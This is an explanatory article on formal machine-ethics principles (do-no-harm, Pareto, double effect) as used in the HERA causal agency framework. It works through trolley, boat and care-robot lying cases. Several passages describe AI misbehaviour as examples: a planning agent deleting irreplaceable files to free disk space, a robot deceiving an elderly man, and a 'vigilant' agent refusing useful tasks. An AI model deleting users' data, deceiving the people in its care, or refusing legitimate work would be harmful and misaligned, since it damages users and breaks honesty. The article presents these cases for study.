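# Do-no-harm and Pareto principles for ethical decisions by machines

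## The basic model of actions, consequences and permissibility

The do-no-harm principle and the Pareto principle are two rules for judging whether an action is morally acceptable by its consequences. The do-no-harm principle forbids any action that causes something bad. The Pareto principle forbids an action when some alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Unlike utilitarianism, neither ranks actions by the sum of their benefits and harms. Both are used in machine ethics, which tries to give robots and software some capacity for moral judgment, because a program can check them once the situation is described in a suitable form. Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents (HERA), a software project that equips robots such as its prototype IMMANUEL with several moral principles, provides such a form.

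One of the project's standard cases is an overloaded boat that is about to sink. If the crew throws the biggest person into the sea, the boat stays afloat and the other three people aboard live. If the crew does nothing, the boat sinks and all four drown.

People who hear this story fill in many details without noticing, but a program needs them spelled out: what the crew can do, what happens in each case and how it comes about, how good or bad each result is, and what the crew is trying to achieve. An *option* is one of the actions open to the agent, including doing nothing, together with everything that then holds. A *consequence* is a fact that holds or fails to hold once the agent has chosen, such as the death of the biggest person. A *utility* is a number that measures how good or bad a fact is, positive for good, negative for bad and zero for neutral. An option is *permissible* under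 a given principle if that principle allows it, so the same option can be permissible under one principle and forbidden under another. A single principle may also permit every option in a choice.

### The parts of a causal agency model

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) puts these ingredients into a fixed format called the causal agency model. The model is a tuple (A, C, F, I, u, W), and each component has a counterpart in the boat example.

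A is the set of action variables, here *throw* and *refrain*. C is the set of consequence variables: *sinks* (the boat goes down), *big dies* and *three die*. Each variable is either true or false, with no probabilities. Only the deaths matter morally, but Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017) explain in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure* why the model also needs a variable for the sinking. A choice between one death and three deaths would misdescribe the case, since the biggest person dies either way, by being thrown overboard or by going down with the others.

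F is a set of structural equations, one for each consequence. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the boat has three:

- *sinks* := ¬*throw*
- *big dies* := *throw* ∨ *sinks*
- *three die* := *sinks*

The right-hand side of an equation written with := determines the left, but not the reverse. If a passing ship tows the boat to safety, *sinks* becomes false, but it does not follow that the crew threw anyone overboard. Such one-way equations come from Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern's work on causation, and Halpern (2015) makes the same point with ordinary arithmetic in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*.

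The function u gives a whole number to each action and consequence, and in practice to the negations of consequences too, so that survival can have a value as well as death. When several facts hold together, their utilities add up. For each action, I lists what the agent intends. Under the 2017 definition, this list must contain the action itself, must never contain both a fact and its negation, and can include only consequences on which the action has some causal influence. For example, a crew that throws someone overboard can intend to save three people by doing so, but cannot intend good weather, because the act does not affect the weather.

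Finally, W is the set of options, each of which makes exactly one action variable true and all the others false. If an agent could do two things at once, the modeller would have to enter the combination as a separate action.

Later versions add background variables, which represent facts that the agent does not control but that affect the result. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) gives the example of a reading lamp. The light goes on if someone presses the switch and the bulb is not broken, and if the light is on, the agent can read. The paper also extends the format to cover whether an action uses a person merely as a means. There is still some interest in the format in that area, and *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (April 2026) lists causal agency models as a topic for future work.

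The program reads a short text file that lists the actions, background facts and consequences, and gives the equations under the heading "mechanisms". A person has to write that file. Nallur (2020), in the survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, counts this as an important weakness of the approach, and the 2017 paper acknowledges it too. When Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues built HERA into a larger agent system in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, they found that users had trouble stating the goal of each action. They had the program infer goals instead, treating a consequence as a goal of an action if it is among the system's general goals and the action causes it.

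### Computing what happens, and what would have happened

The equations determine exactly one set of facts for each option the agent can pick, provided that they contain no loops. One variable *depends* on another if, for some setting of the remaining variables, flipping the second changes the first. HERA accepts only acyclic models, in which no chain of dependences leads from a variable back to itself. A program can therefore compute the consequences in levels, starting with those that depend only on actions and background facts, then those that also depend on first-level consequences, and so on.

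In the boat example, *sinks* is on level one and the two death variables, *big dies* and *three die*, are on level two. If the crew throws, *sinks* and *three die* are false, and *big dies* is true because *throw* is true. If the crew refrains, *sinks* and both death variables are true.

That gives the facts but not their causes. To find causes, the model uses an *intervention*, which removes whatever normally determines one variable's value, sets that variable to true or false, and recomputes the rest. Only variables downstream of the one that was set can change.

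The 2017 paper words this step badly. Taken literally, its rule keeps every unforced variable at its previous value, so no intervention could change any other variable and nothing would cause anything. In the paper's examples, however, these variables are clearly recomputed, and a year later Lindner and Bentzen state correctly that unforced variables get their values from their equations.

With interventions in hand the definition of a cause is short. A fact y is an *actual but-for cause* of a fact φ in option w if and only if

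1. y and φ both hold in w, and
2. φ fails to hold when an intervention makes y false and leaves the agent's choice otherwise as it was.

In the notation of the papers, the test for causation is M, w ⊨ y ∧ φ and M<sub>{¬y}</sub>, w ⊨ ¬φ, where M is the model, ∧ is "and", and ⊨ means "makes true". Lawyers use the same test when they ask whether the damage would have occurred but for the defendant's act. The test is known to fail when a second cause would have produced the same outcome without the first. Halpern offers richer definitions for such cases, but HERA uses the simple version.

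In the boat example, the test takes the option in which the crew throws and sets *throw* to false. Then *sinks* and *three die* both become true, so the throw is a but-for cause of the three surviving. But *big dies* stays true, now because the boat sinks, so by this definition the throw is not a cause of the death of the person whom the crew threw into the sea. Many readers will object to this result, and much of the later discussion depends on it.

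The papers use *direct consequence* more broadly than the name suggests, for any consequence of which the action is a but-for cause, no matter how many steps lie between them. For example, being able to read is a direct consequence of pressing the light switch, even though the lamp has to come on first.

### The three running cases

The 2017 paper models two other dilemmas besides the boat. In the runaway trolley case, a trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the lying case, a care robot has to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise and eat well, but he is not interested. The robot falsely tells him that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. Because he believes this, he takes up daily exercise and becomes healthy.

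| | Equations | Utilities | Intended by acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | *one dies* := *switch*; *five die* := ¬*switch* | *one dies* −1, ¬*one dies* +1; *five die* −5, ¬*five die* +5 | *switch*, ¬*five die* |
| Boat | *sinks* := ¬*throw*; *big dies* := *throw* ∨ *sinks*; *three die* := *sinks* | *big dies* −1, ¬*big dies* +1; *three die* −3, ¬*three die* +3 | *throw*, ¬*three die* |
| Lying | *false belief* := *lie*; *motivated* := *false belief*; *exercises* := *motivated*; *healthy* := *exercises* | *false belief* −1; *healthy* +5, ¬*healthy* −5 | *lie*, *healthy* |

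Each case also has the action *refrain*, which appears in none of the equations. Facts without a number in the table, such as the sinking of the boat or Mr Smith's motivation, do not count in themselves.

In both the trolley and boat dilemmas, the loss is small if the agent acts and large if it does not, but the equations show a difference in who dies. The person who dies if the bystander acts on the railway would otherwise be safe, while the person who dies if the crew acts on the boat would die anyway. Kuhnert and colleagues sort dilemmas into two types according to whether the victims of acting are a separate group from the victims of inaction or a part of it.

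In the lying case, the bad effect causes the good one. Mr Smith's false belief motivates him to exercise, which improves his health, so an intervention that removed the belief would also remove the exercise and the health benefit. In the trolley case, the death of the one person contributes nothing to the survival of the five. If an intervention kept that person alive even though the switch was thrown, the five would still survive.

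The numbers in the trolley and boat cases are counts of lives, and little about them is debatable except whether survival should have a positive value at all. The −1 for the lie is more of a choice. Lindner and colleagues assign it to the false belief, as would a consequentialist, who holds that actions are wrong only because of their consequences. They note that someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself can assign the −1 to the action *lie* instead.

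### Why refraining appears in no equation

Refraining has its own variable, *refrain*, because ¬*throw* is equivalent to doing nothing only when throwing and refraining are the only two actions. If the crew could also throw the cargo overboard, ¬*throw* would be true both when they did that and when they did nothing.

HERA then keeps the variable *refrain* out of every equation. The boat sinks because ¬*throw* is true, and *refrain* merely happens to be true at the same time. The but-for test shows this by taking the option in which the crew refrains, forcing *refrain* to be false, and recomputing. *Throw* is still false, so the boat still sinks and four people still drown. Refraining is therefore not a but-for cause of the sinking or the deaths. Lindner and Möllney's *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* presents this as how causal agency models separate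 causing harm from letting it happen. It also gives refraining a utility of zero and an intention list that contains only the refraining itself. The University of Edinburgh's teaching slides on HERA, *Machine Ethics*, likewise treat remaining inactive as a neutral act.

The arrangement also makes refraining the baseline against which the model compares every other action. Forcing *throw* to be false leaves a state in which the crew performs neither action. This state is not one of the options, since each option contains exactly one action, but its consequences are the same as if the crew had refrained, because *refrain* has no causal effect. The model therefore always compares an action with doing nothing, rather than with the next best action.

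These causal results depend on how the modeller writes the equations, and so will the verdicts of any principle based on causes. If the modeller replaces *sinks* := ¬*throw* with *sinks* := *refrain*, the facts stay the same under both options, so nobody could tell the two versions apart by watching what happens. But refraining becomes a but-for cause of all four deaths, because forcing it to be false keeps the boat afloat. Throwing also becomes a but-for cause of the biggest person's death, because with *throw* and *refrain* both false the boat does not sink and nobody dies.

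### What each principle asks of the model

HERA represents a moral principle as a logical formula and checks whether an option satisfies it. Four such principles are relevant below.

- The do-no-harm principle permits an action if and only if it causes no bad consequence.
- The Pareto principle permits an option if and only if no available option dominates it, that is, has all its good consequences and no bad ones that it lacks, and is strictly better in at least one respect.
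- The utilitarian principle permits an option if and only if no other option has a higher sum of utilities.
- The principle of double effect lets an agent accept harm as an unintended and proportionate side effect, but never as a goal or a means.

The principles use different parts of the model. The utilitarian and Pareto principles depend only on which facts hold under each option and on the utilities of those facts, so rewriting *sinks* := ¬*throw* as *sinks* := *refrain* affects neither. The do-no-harm principle also requires the equations, because it depends on what the action causes. Double effect requires all of this and the list of intentions.

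The utility assigned to survival can matter to one principle and not to another. Kuhnert and colleagues consider setting it to zero, because people who stay alive are no better off than they were, and report that this would not change their findings. But they were comparing only the utilitarian and Pareto principles. Double effect, as the 2017 paper defines it, also requires the agent to intend at least one consequence with positive utility. If survival has zero utility, a bystander who throws the switch to save five people intends no such consequence.

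## The do-no-harm principle

The principle takes its name from the medical maxim "first, do no harm", often quoted in Latin as *primum non nocere*. Some early versions of the Hippocratic Oath contain a promise to abstain from doing harm, but none contains the maxim. Many people nevertheless attribute it to the oath, as do Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) in *Designing robots that do no harm*. The closest ancient text is an instruction to physicians in the Hippocratic *Epidemics* to do good or to do no harm, which gives neither aim priority. The idea that avoiding harm comes first seems to be modern. In 1844 Elisha Bartlett credited it to the Paris clinician Auguste François Chomel, who taught that doing good is only the second law of treatment.

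Modern bioethicists call the duty not to harm patients *non-maleficence* and list it alongside beneficence (the duty to help them), justice and respect for patients' autonomy. Hutler and colleagues, a team of philosophers, bioethicists and engineers, describe non-maleficence as a minimum standard for professional conduct. Because helping is a separate duty, a doctor who lets a harm happen can still satisfy non-maleficence, even if it would forbid the doctor from causing that harm.

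Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from his 1942 story "Runaround", is stricter than the do-no-harm principle. It forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Hutler and colleagues note that this blurs the line between not harming and helping. The do-no-harm principle includes only the prohibition on injuring.

### Harm constraints in automated planning

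Weld and Etzioni (1994) brought Asimov's law into working software in *The First Law of Robotics*. Their paper is about planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. In one of their examples, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent obeys by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup.

Their remedy was a type of rule called *dont-disturb*, which names a condition that the agent must never make false. For the disk, the condition is that each file either still exists or has a copy on tape. Formally, let W<sub>0</sub> be the state of the world at the start and W<sub>j</sub> the state after the agent's j-th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if every instance of C that holds in W<sub>0</sub> also holds in every W<sub>j</sub>. The agent does not have to repair anything that was already wrong. If the rule protects a user's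 files from being readable by others and one file is readable at the start, the agent may leave it readable.

A weaker rule, *restore*, lets the agent disturb something as long as it puts it back by the end, for example by recompressing files that it had to open. An agent must refuse an order that it can carry out only by violating a dont-disturb rule, but it may leave something unrestored if that is the only way to carry out the order.

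Before the planner adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb rule. For example, deleting the file *paper.tex*, which exists at the start and has no copy on tape, would break the rule. The planner can either add a step that copies the file to tape first or drop the deletion and look for another way to free space. Weld and Etzioni chose such rules over a utility function to reduce computation. With a utility function, the planner has to find the best plan, and in the worst case it must examine all of them, whereas with constraints it can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal and breaks no rule.

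They also assumed that only the agent changes the world. Nothing then gets worse unless the agent makes it worse, so for a single action, comparing the result with the starting state gives the same answer as comparing it with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The runaway trolley breaks this assumption. All five people are alive at the start, so measured against that state, even a bystander who stood still would seem to have disturbed something. HERA avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing.

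Few computer scientists followed this line of work. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers and found far more discussion of utilitarianism than of do-no-harm. They list only two works under do-no-harm.

### The formal definition

Lindner and Möllney define the principle as follows. An action α is permissible in model M if and only if

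M, w<sub>α</sub> ⊨ ⋀<sub>c</sub> (Bad(c) → ¬Causes(α, c)).

Here w<sub>α</sub> is the option in which the agent performs α, the large ⋀ means "for every consequence c", and → means "if, then". The formula means that the action causes no bad consequence. *Causes* stands for the but-for test, and c can also be a negated fact, so losing something good can count as a harm.

The paper misprints the condition for Bad(c) as 0 < u(c), which is also its condition for Good(c). The condition for Bad(c) should be a utility below zero, u(c) < 0, as it is in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel. The error would matter to a programmer who copied the formula. In Lindner and Möllney's example, a trolley threatens one person, and pulling a lever would send it towards another. The misprinted condition would forbid pulling the lever because doing so saves the first person,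 and would not count the second person's death as bad.

An action fails the test only if it causes at least one bad fact. Bad facts that it does not cause do not count. Good facts cannot make up for a harm, because the formula does not include them. The formula also leaves out the utility of the action itself, which Lindner and Möllney address in a separate deontological principle that permits any action that is not bad in itself.

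### Verdicts on the trolley, the boat and the lie

The 2017 HERA paper lists do-no-harm among the project's principles but gives no verdicts for it on the three running cases. The verdicts follow from the definition and the equations.

| Option | Bad facts that hold | Does the action cause them? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | *one dies* | Yes | Forbidden |
| Leave the switch | *five die* | No | Permitted |
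| Throw the biggest person overboard | *big dies* | No | Permitted |
| Leave everyone on the boat | *big dies*, *three die* | No | Permitted |
| Lie to Mr Smith | *false belief* | Yes | Forbidden |
| Do not lie | ¬*healthy* | No | Permitted |

In the trolley case, an intervention that sets *switch* to false keeps the one person alive, so pulling the switch causes that person's death and the principle forbids it, regardless of the five people it saves. Lindner and Möllney remark that putting more people on the track would change nothing for the principles they consider, so the do-no-harm principle would also forbid pulling the switch to save five thousand.

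In the boat case, by contrast, the principle permits the crew to throw the biggest person overboard. That person dies either way, so the throw is not a but-for cause of the death. The principle also permits the crew to do nothing, even though the throw saves three lives and kills no one who would otherwise survive. The objection that a rule against harm should not let a crew drown someone is an objection to the but-for test, which is discussed again under causation.

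Do-no-harm forbids the lie because it causes a false belief with utility −1, which the +5 for health cannot offset. This verdict depends on the modeller assigning the −1 to the false belief. A modeller who thinks lying is wrong in itself might instead assign it to the action *lie*. The lie then causes nothing bad, so do-no-harm permits it, and the robot may lie unless it also checks the deontological principle.

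### The case for the principle

The principle is attractive to someone building a machine because it needs no weights. Only the sign of each utility matters, so changing the −1 for the false belief to −1,000 does not change any verdict. Two people who disagree about how many broken arms are as bad as one death can still agree on what the robot may do, provided they agree on which facts are bad and what causes what. The program also does not need information about the agent's intentions or a comparison of all the available actions.

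Someone still has to list the bad facts. Hutler and colleagues call such a list a *harm ontology*, and one of them is building it as a network that links objects in a scene to hazards, and hazards to people's weaknesses. On this approach, danger is a relation between a feature of an object and a person vulnerable to it. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into someone's toe does no harm worth recording, but a supermarket cleaning robot that knocks away an elderly customer's cane may cause a serious injury. The list also has to cover emotional, financial and reputational harm. Elderly people can become as attached to a robotic pet as to a living one, so a robot could hurt them without touching them. Making the list is a great deal of work, but a utilitarian robot would require more, because it needs the same list and a number for every item on it.

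The moral argument for the do-no-harm principle is that people are separate. A patient who accepts a painful treatment gets both the pain and the cure. But when a train is diverted to save five people, the person on the sidetrack dies and only the others benefit. Summing utilities ignores this difference because it adds up gains and losses without regard to whose they are. Hutler and colleagues describe non-maleficence as treating every human being as an independent entity whom nobody may harm, even to protect many others, and they conclude that it rules out killing one person to save five.

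Under the principle, the agent also always has a permissible choice as long as it can refrain and refraining causes nothing in the model, because an action that causes nothing causes nothing bad. HERA ensures that refraining causes nothing by keeping *refrain* out of every equation.

The guarantee fails if refraining is not inert. With *sinks* := *refrain* in the boat model, doing nothing causes four deaths and throwing causes one, so the principle forbids both. Something similar can happen outside the models when a robot has already started a task. Hutler and colleagues give the example of a surgical robot that leaves a sponge inside the patient. If an infection follows, they say, the robot has caused it and not merely allowed it. Such a robot cannot safely stop halfway, and a model in which it can is wrong.

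For robots in healthcare, Hutler and colleagues add an argument from professional duty. Under their "Partnership Principle", people may work with an autonomous robot on a task only if they reasonably believe that the robot will carry it out without violating their own obligations. Otherwise a surgeon could escape a duty by handing the task to a machine with laxer rules. Mismatched rules also make it hard for partners to predict each other. Hutler and colleagues illustrate this with Kant's story of a servant who tells a murderer at the door that the master is out. The master, hearing the murderer come in, has meanwhile slipped out at the back, where the murderer catches him. If medical staff must not harm patients, any robot they give a potentially harmful task must not harm patients either. The argument is plausible, but it supports whatever version of non-maleficence doctors actually follow,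 which permits surgery.

### Two variants

Lindner and colleagues describe two principles related to do-no-harm in their work on planning. The *Asimovian principle* restores the second half of the First Law. It forbids an option if, at the end, some bad fact holds that another available option would have prevented, whether or not the agent caused it.

This corrects the verdict on the boat. Leaving everyone aboard is forbidden because throwing the biggest person overboard would have saved the other three, and throwing that person overboard is permissible because the biggest person could not have been saved either way. On the railway, however, the Asimovian principle forbids both options. Throwing the switch is forbidden because leaving it alone would have prevented one death, and leaving it alone is forbidden because throwing it would have prevented five. The same happens with the lie, since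 lying leaves an avoidable false belief and not lying leaves avoidable ill health. Under this principle, an agent has no permissible choice whenever each option avoids a harm that the other brings.

Weld and Etzioni had already identified practical problems with a duty to prevent harm. They called an agent *vigilant* if it stops people from harming themselves, and they expected users to find vigilance extremely annoying. The message that asks whether a user really wants to delete all files was, in their view, a primitive form of vigilance. A more ambitious version might tidy up after a person who is still at work, because it lacks information about what the person is trying to do. It might also refuse useful tasks and spend all its time looking for dangers to avert.

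The *do-no-instrumental-harm principle* allows harm as a side effect, but not as a means to the agent's goal. To apply it, one removes the harm from the action's effects, keeps the other effects, and checks whether the agent still reaches the goal. If the person on the sidetrack survived, the five would still live, so throwing the switch is permissible. In the footbridge case, a bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a big man off a bridge into its path. Without his body on the track, the trolley would hit the five, so his death is a means and the principle forbids the push. It also forbids the lie to Mr Smith, because his health depends on the false belief.

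Lindner and colleagues show that this variant forbids some plans that do-no-harm permits, although one would expect it to permit all of them and more. In their example, a harm would occur whatever the agent did, but the agent's plan depends on it. Do-no-harm permits the plan because the agent does not cause the harm, while do-no-instrumental-harm forbids it because the agent uses the harm.

### Surgery, vaccination and standing by

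Suppose that a patient will die without an operation. A minimal model has two equations, *wound* := *operate* and *dies* := ¬*operate*, with a utility of −1 for the wound and −100 for the death. Do-no-harm forbids the operation because it causes the wound, but permits letting the patient die because refraining causes nothing. It also forbids vaccination, because the needle causes a sore arm, even if the vaccine prevents a fatal infection. The principle depends only on the signs of the utilities, so the result is the same however large the benefit or small the harm caused. This spares the designer from choosing weights, but it also prevents a medical robot from giving ordinary treatments that cause minor harm.

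The variants do not help much here. The Asimovian principle forbids both operating and not operating, since each leaves an avoidable harm. Do-no-instrumental-harm permits the vaccination, because the soreness does nothing to create immunity. But it forbids the operation if the surgeon has to cut the patient open to reach the diseased organ, because the wound is then a means to the cure.

Hutler and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and answer that a robot surgeon must recognise that a proper incision is not a harm in the context of surgery, while a flawed incision or an accidentally nicked artery is. The patient must consent where possible, and the surgeon must close the wound and see that it heals. They insist that this differs from weighing costs against benefits. In a causal agency model, though, the robot would need a utility of zero for the incision and a negative one for the nicked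 artery, and the modeller would have to set these utilities beforehand for every procedure. The only apparent reason to give the incision a zero is that it serves the patient's good, so the modeller would still be weighing costs against benefits on the robot's behalf.

Non-maleficence also has a softer version, on which doctors should choose the treatment that is safest overall, even if a riskier one might achieve more. On this view, a surgeon should avoid a dangerous operation even if it might save a limb. But choosing the safest treatment means comparing treatments that may all do some harm, and the formal principle cannot rank them because it forbids them all. The later discussion of risk covers what a robot should do when harm is possible but not certain.

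The opposite objection is that the principle requires too little. It permits the bystander to let five people die, which one may defend on the grounds that saving them would kill the person on the sidetrack. But the principle still permits the bystander to do nothing when the sidetrack is empty and throwing the switch would save five people without harming anyone. Similarly, a lifeguard robot could comply with the principle without ever entering the water. Hutler and colleagues can accept this because they treat non-maleficence as a minimum requirement and expect other principles to supplement it, but the objection still applies to programming a robot with do-no-harm alone.

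### Net harm, thresholds and a duty to rescue

One way to permit surgery is to count net harm per person. The robot adds up the good and bad consequences of its action for each person, and the action is forbidden only if someone's total is below zero. Surgery that saves a patient's life does the patient more good than harm, so it is permissible. The person on the sidetrack would be killed and gain nothing, so throwing the switch remains forbidden. This preserves the moral argument for the principle, because no one is left worse off for another's benefit, but it loses some of the practical advantage, because the robot now needs weights for each person's gains and losses.

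This test also makes the lie permissible. Mr Smith gets −1 for his false belief and +5 for his health, a total of +4, so the robot may deceive him for his own good. Anyone who objects to that also needs a rule about consent, which Hutler and colleagues mention in their discussion of the incision. The 2017 version of HERA could not apply the test anyway. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not represent the people affected, so a program cannot tell whether the person harmed also receives a compensating benefit.

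This reply accounts for the sore arm from a vaccination, but not for a rare fatal reaction. If one recipient in a million dies from the vaccine, that recipient's total is negative even though the programme saves thousands of others, so in hindsight that injection violated the rule.

Another reply is to set a threshold. With a lower threshold, the robot ignores harms below a certain size, such as sore arms and bumped toes, but not an amputation. This requires a common scale, which the running cases lack. A lie and a death both have a utility of −1, because the numbers in each model only had to make sense within that model. Small harms can also add up, and a robot could cause a million people a trivial loss each without ever crossing the threshold. An upper threshold lifts the ban on harm when enough is at stake. If the limit is a thousand lives, the bystander may sacrifice one person to save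 a thousand but must let 999 die. Few people would defend that exact limit, and the robot has to count lives again to apply it.

Do-no-harm also permits standing by while others come to harm, and fixing this calls for a duty to rescue. The Asimovian principle includes such a duty but leads to contradictions because it requires rescues even when they harm someone. A more modest duty would apply only among the options that do-no-harm permits. The bystander would then have to throw the switch if the sidetrack is empty but not if someone is standing on it, and the crew of the boat would have to save the three people.

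How far the duty extends depends on the robot's job. Hutler and colleagues speak of a *sphere of responsibility*. A care robot that cannot climb stairs is not responsible for preventing an accident on the upper floor, but may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it can perceive that the accident has happened. They suggest that a robot may have to stop a young child from swallowing a small object, but may not have to prevent a competent adult from taking risks.

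Even the modest duty needs careful wording. Suppose two swimmers are drowning on opposite sides of a pier and a robot can reach only one. Neither rescue harms anyone, but each leaves a death that the other rescue would have prevented. If the duty forbids every option that leaves an avoidable death, it forbids both rescues as well as inaction. It should forbid only inaction, because either rescue is better than inaction for one swimmer and no worse for the other.

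## The Pareto principle over good and bad consequences

Economists would call rescuing either swimmer a *Pareto improvement* on doing nothing, because it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The term is named after the Italian engineer and economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923). A situation is *Pareto efficient* if nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Pareto called these situations optimal, which is a little misleading, since there are usually many of them and some are very unequal. If two people share a whole pie and a third gets nothing, the division is efficient, because the third person can only get a slice if one of the others gets less.

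Economists apply the Pareto principle by comparing how well off each person is, but HERA's models contain no people, so Lindner and colleagues compare options consequence by consequence. The two methods differ when the same person both gains and loses. In the surgery example, the operation leaves the patient better off overall and nobody worse off, so an economist would count it as an improvement on letting the patient die. In HERA, the wound and the death are separate consequences and each option avoids only one of them, so neither option is better in every respect.

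Comparing facts therefore yields fewer improvements than comparing people, but it can take account of things that affect nobody's welfare, such as a broken promise that no one ever discovers.

### Dominance and permissibility

For an option w, let G(w) be the set of good consequences that hold in w (those with a utility above zero), and let B(w) be the set of bad ones (those with a utility below zero). Both sets can include negated facts such as ¬*five die*. Under the 2017 definition, w *dominates* v if and only if

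1. G(v) ⊆ G(w), meaning that w has every good consequence that v has,
2. B(w) ⊆ B(v), meaning that w has no bad consequence that v lacks, and
3. w also has a good consequence that v lacks, or avoids a bad one that v has.

An option is permissible under the Pareto principle if and only if no available option dominates it.

Kuhnert and colleagues give almost the same definition but count a fact as bad if its utility is zero or less. Taken literally, this changes the result in the boat case. When the crew throws the biggest person overboard, the boat stays afloat, and that fact has a utility of zero because only deaths and survivals have values. Staying afloat would then count as a bad consequence that the crew could avoid by doing nothing, so throwing would not dominate. Their calculation lists the biggest person's death as the only bad consequence of throwing, which is right only if facts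 with zero utility are not bad. They also remark that survival could have a utility of zero without changing the findings. This requires the same condition, because otherwise the survival of the three people would count as a bad consequence of saving them.

With "bad" meaning below zero, the running cases come out as follows.

| Option | Good consequences | Bad consequences | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
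| Throw the switch | ¬*five die* | *one dies* | Permitted |
| Leave the switch | ¬*one dies* | *five die* | Permitted |
| Throw the biggest person overboard | ¬*three die* | *big dies* | Permitted |
| Leave everyone on the boat | None | *big dies*, *three die* | Forbidden |
| Lie to Mr Smith | *healthy* | *false belief* | Permitted |
| Do not lie | None | ¬*healthy* | Permitted |

On the railway, each option has a good consequence that the other lacks, so neither dominates and the bystander may do either. On the boat, doing nothing has no good consequences, and the biggest person's death, the only bad consequence of throwing them overboard, happens either way. Throwing therefore dominates, and the crew must do it. The lie brings Mr Smith health but also a false belief that he would not have if the robot kept quiet, so the robot may lie or not.

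Kuhnert and colleagues add two cases with the same structures. In one, doctors can save a pregnant woman or her triplets but not both, and the principle permits either choice, as on the railway. In the other, terrorists are about to crash a hijacked plane into a populated area, and the military can shoot it down over a deserted area. The passengers die either way, so the principle requires the military to shoot, as it requires the crew to throw.

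A modeller who thinks lying is wrong in itself might move the −1 from the false belief to the action *lie*. This makes the lie permissible under do-no-harm but compulsory under the Pareto principle. Lying now dominates not lying, because it has one good consequence and no bad ones, while not lying has one bad consequence and no good ones.

### Why there is always a permissible option

The Pareto principle always permits at least one option in a choice among finitely many. Each option can be scored by subtracting the number of its bad consequences from the number of its good ones. If w dominates v, then w has at least as many good consequences and at most as many bad ones, and at least one of these numbers differs, so w has the higher score. Nothing can therefore dominate an option with the highest score, and a finite set of options always contains one.

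The score is only a device for the proof. Options with low scores can be permissible too, and the principle does not rank the options it permits.

Neither do-no-harm nor the Asimovian principle has this guarantee in general. The Pareto principle does not treat refraining specially, so it also avoids do-no-harm's leniency towards bystanders. If the sidetrack is empty, throwing the switch saves five people and has no bad consequence. It therefore dominates leaving the switch alone, and the bystander must throw it.

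### Dominance and the choice of weights

Unlike the utilitarian principle, the Pareto principle never adds up utilities. However, an option is Pareto-permissible if and only if it is permissible under the utilitarian principle for *some* assignment of utilities with the same signs as the original. Neutral facts must stay at zero, while good facts must stay good and bad facts bad, but their utilities can change freely in size.

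Suppose first that v dominates w, and choose any utilities with the right signs. The two options share all of w's good facts and all of v's bad facts, and these cancel when one total is subtracted from the other. What remains is

U(v) − U(w) = (the utilities of the good facts that only v has) + (the sizes of the bad facts that only w has).

Every term on the right is positive, and there is at least one because v dominates w. So v has a higher total than w under every assignment of sizes, and w is never best.

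Now suppose that nothing dominates w. Let n be the number of good and bad facts in the model, and let K be a number larger than n. Assign utilities as follows:

- K to each good fact that w has, and 1 to every other good fact
- −K to each bad fact that w avoids, and −1 to every other bad fact

If another option v has exactly the same good and bad facts as w, their totals are equal. If they differ, v must lack one of w's good facts or have a bad fact that w avoids, since otherwise v would dominate w. Either way, v loses at least K relative to w. It can gain only 1 for each good fact that w lacks and 1 for each of w's bad facts that it avoids, at most n altogether. Because K is larger than n, w has the higher total. No option has a higher total than w under these utilities, so the utilitarian principle permits w.

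In the trolley case, for example, four facts have values, so K can be 5. Leaving the switch alone is justified if the one person's survival is worth +5, that person's death −5, the survival of the five +1 and their deaths −1. Leaving the switch then totals 5 − 1 = 4, and throwing it totals −4. These are the original utilities with the two groups swapped. No such assignment justifies the crew leaving everyone on the boat, because the death of the biggest person counts equally against both options and every other difference favours throwing that person overboard.

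The result also confirms Kuhnert and colleagues' claim that any action utilitarianism permits is Pareto-permissible, since the original utilities are one of the assignments with the right signs.

A related result in economics is that an outcome is Pareto efficient if it maximises a weighted sum of people's welfare, with a positive weight for everyone. The converse needs further assumptions and can fail when welfare comes in degrees. Suppose a care robot can spend three hours with Ann, three hours with Ben, or, because of the walk between their houses, one hour with each. The compromise is efficient, since either alternative takes an hour from someone. But if an hour has weight a for Ann and b for Ben, the compromise maximises the weighted sum only if a + b is at least 3a and at least 3b. Then b must be at least twice a and a at least twice b, which is impossible with positive weights. The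 problem does not arise in HERA, because its facts are either true or false and each has its own utility.

### The case for the principle

The best argument for the Pareto principle is that every way of weighing the same goods and bads would also forbid any option the principle forbids. People who want a robot to weigh consequences have to agree on the weights, and they may never do so. The Pareto principle, like do-no-harm, requires them to agree only on the signs of the utilities, not on their sizes. Kuhnert and colleagues regard the principle as a requirement of rationality, since there is no reason to choose an option when an alternative is better in some respects and worse in none.

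The principle also needs less information about causes than do-no-harm, because it depends only on which facts hold under each option. However, it permits everything that at least one weighing would permit, even if nobody would defend that weighing. For example, it permits leaving the switch alone, which is best only if one life counts for more than five.

### Large harms and small ones

Lindner and colleagues give an extreme example based on Stuart Armstrong's "Cake or Death" problem. A robot can kill three people or bake them a cake, and it does not know which is good. (The later discussion of risk covers how its beliefs change.) In one of the robot's four models, both are bad. The deaths have a utility of −3, and the cake, which nobody wants, has −1. The utilitarian principle permits only baking. The Pareto principle permits both, because each option has one bad consequence that the other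 lacks.

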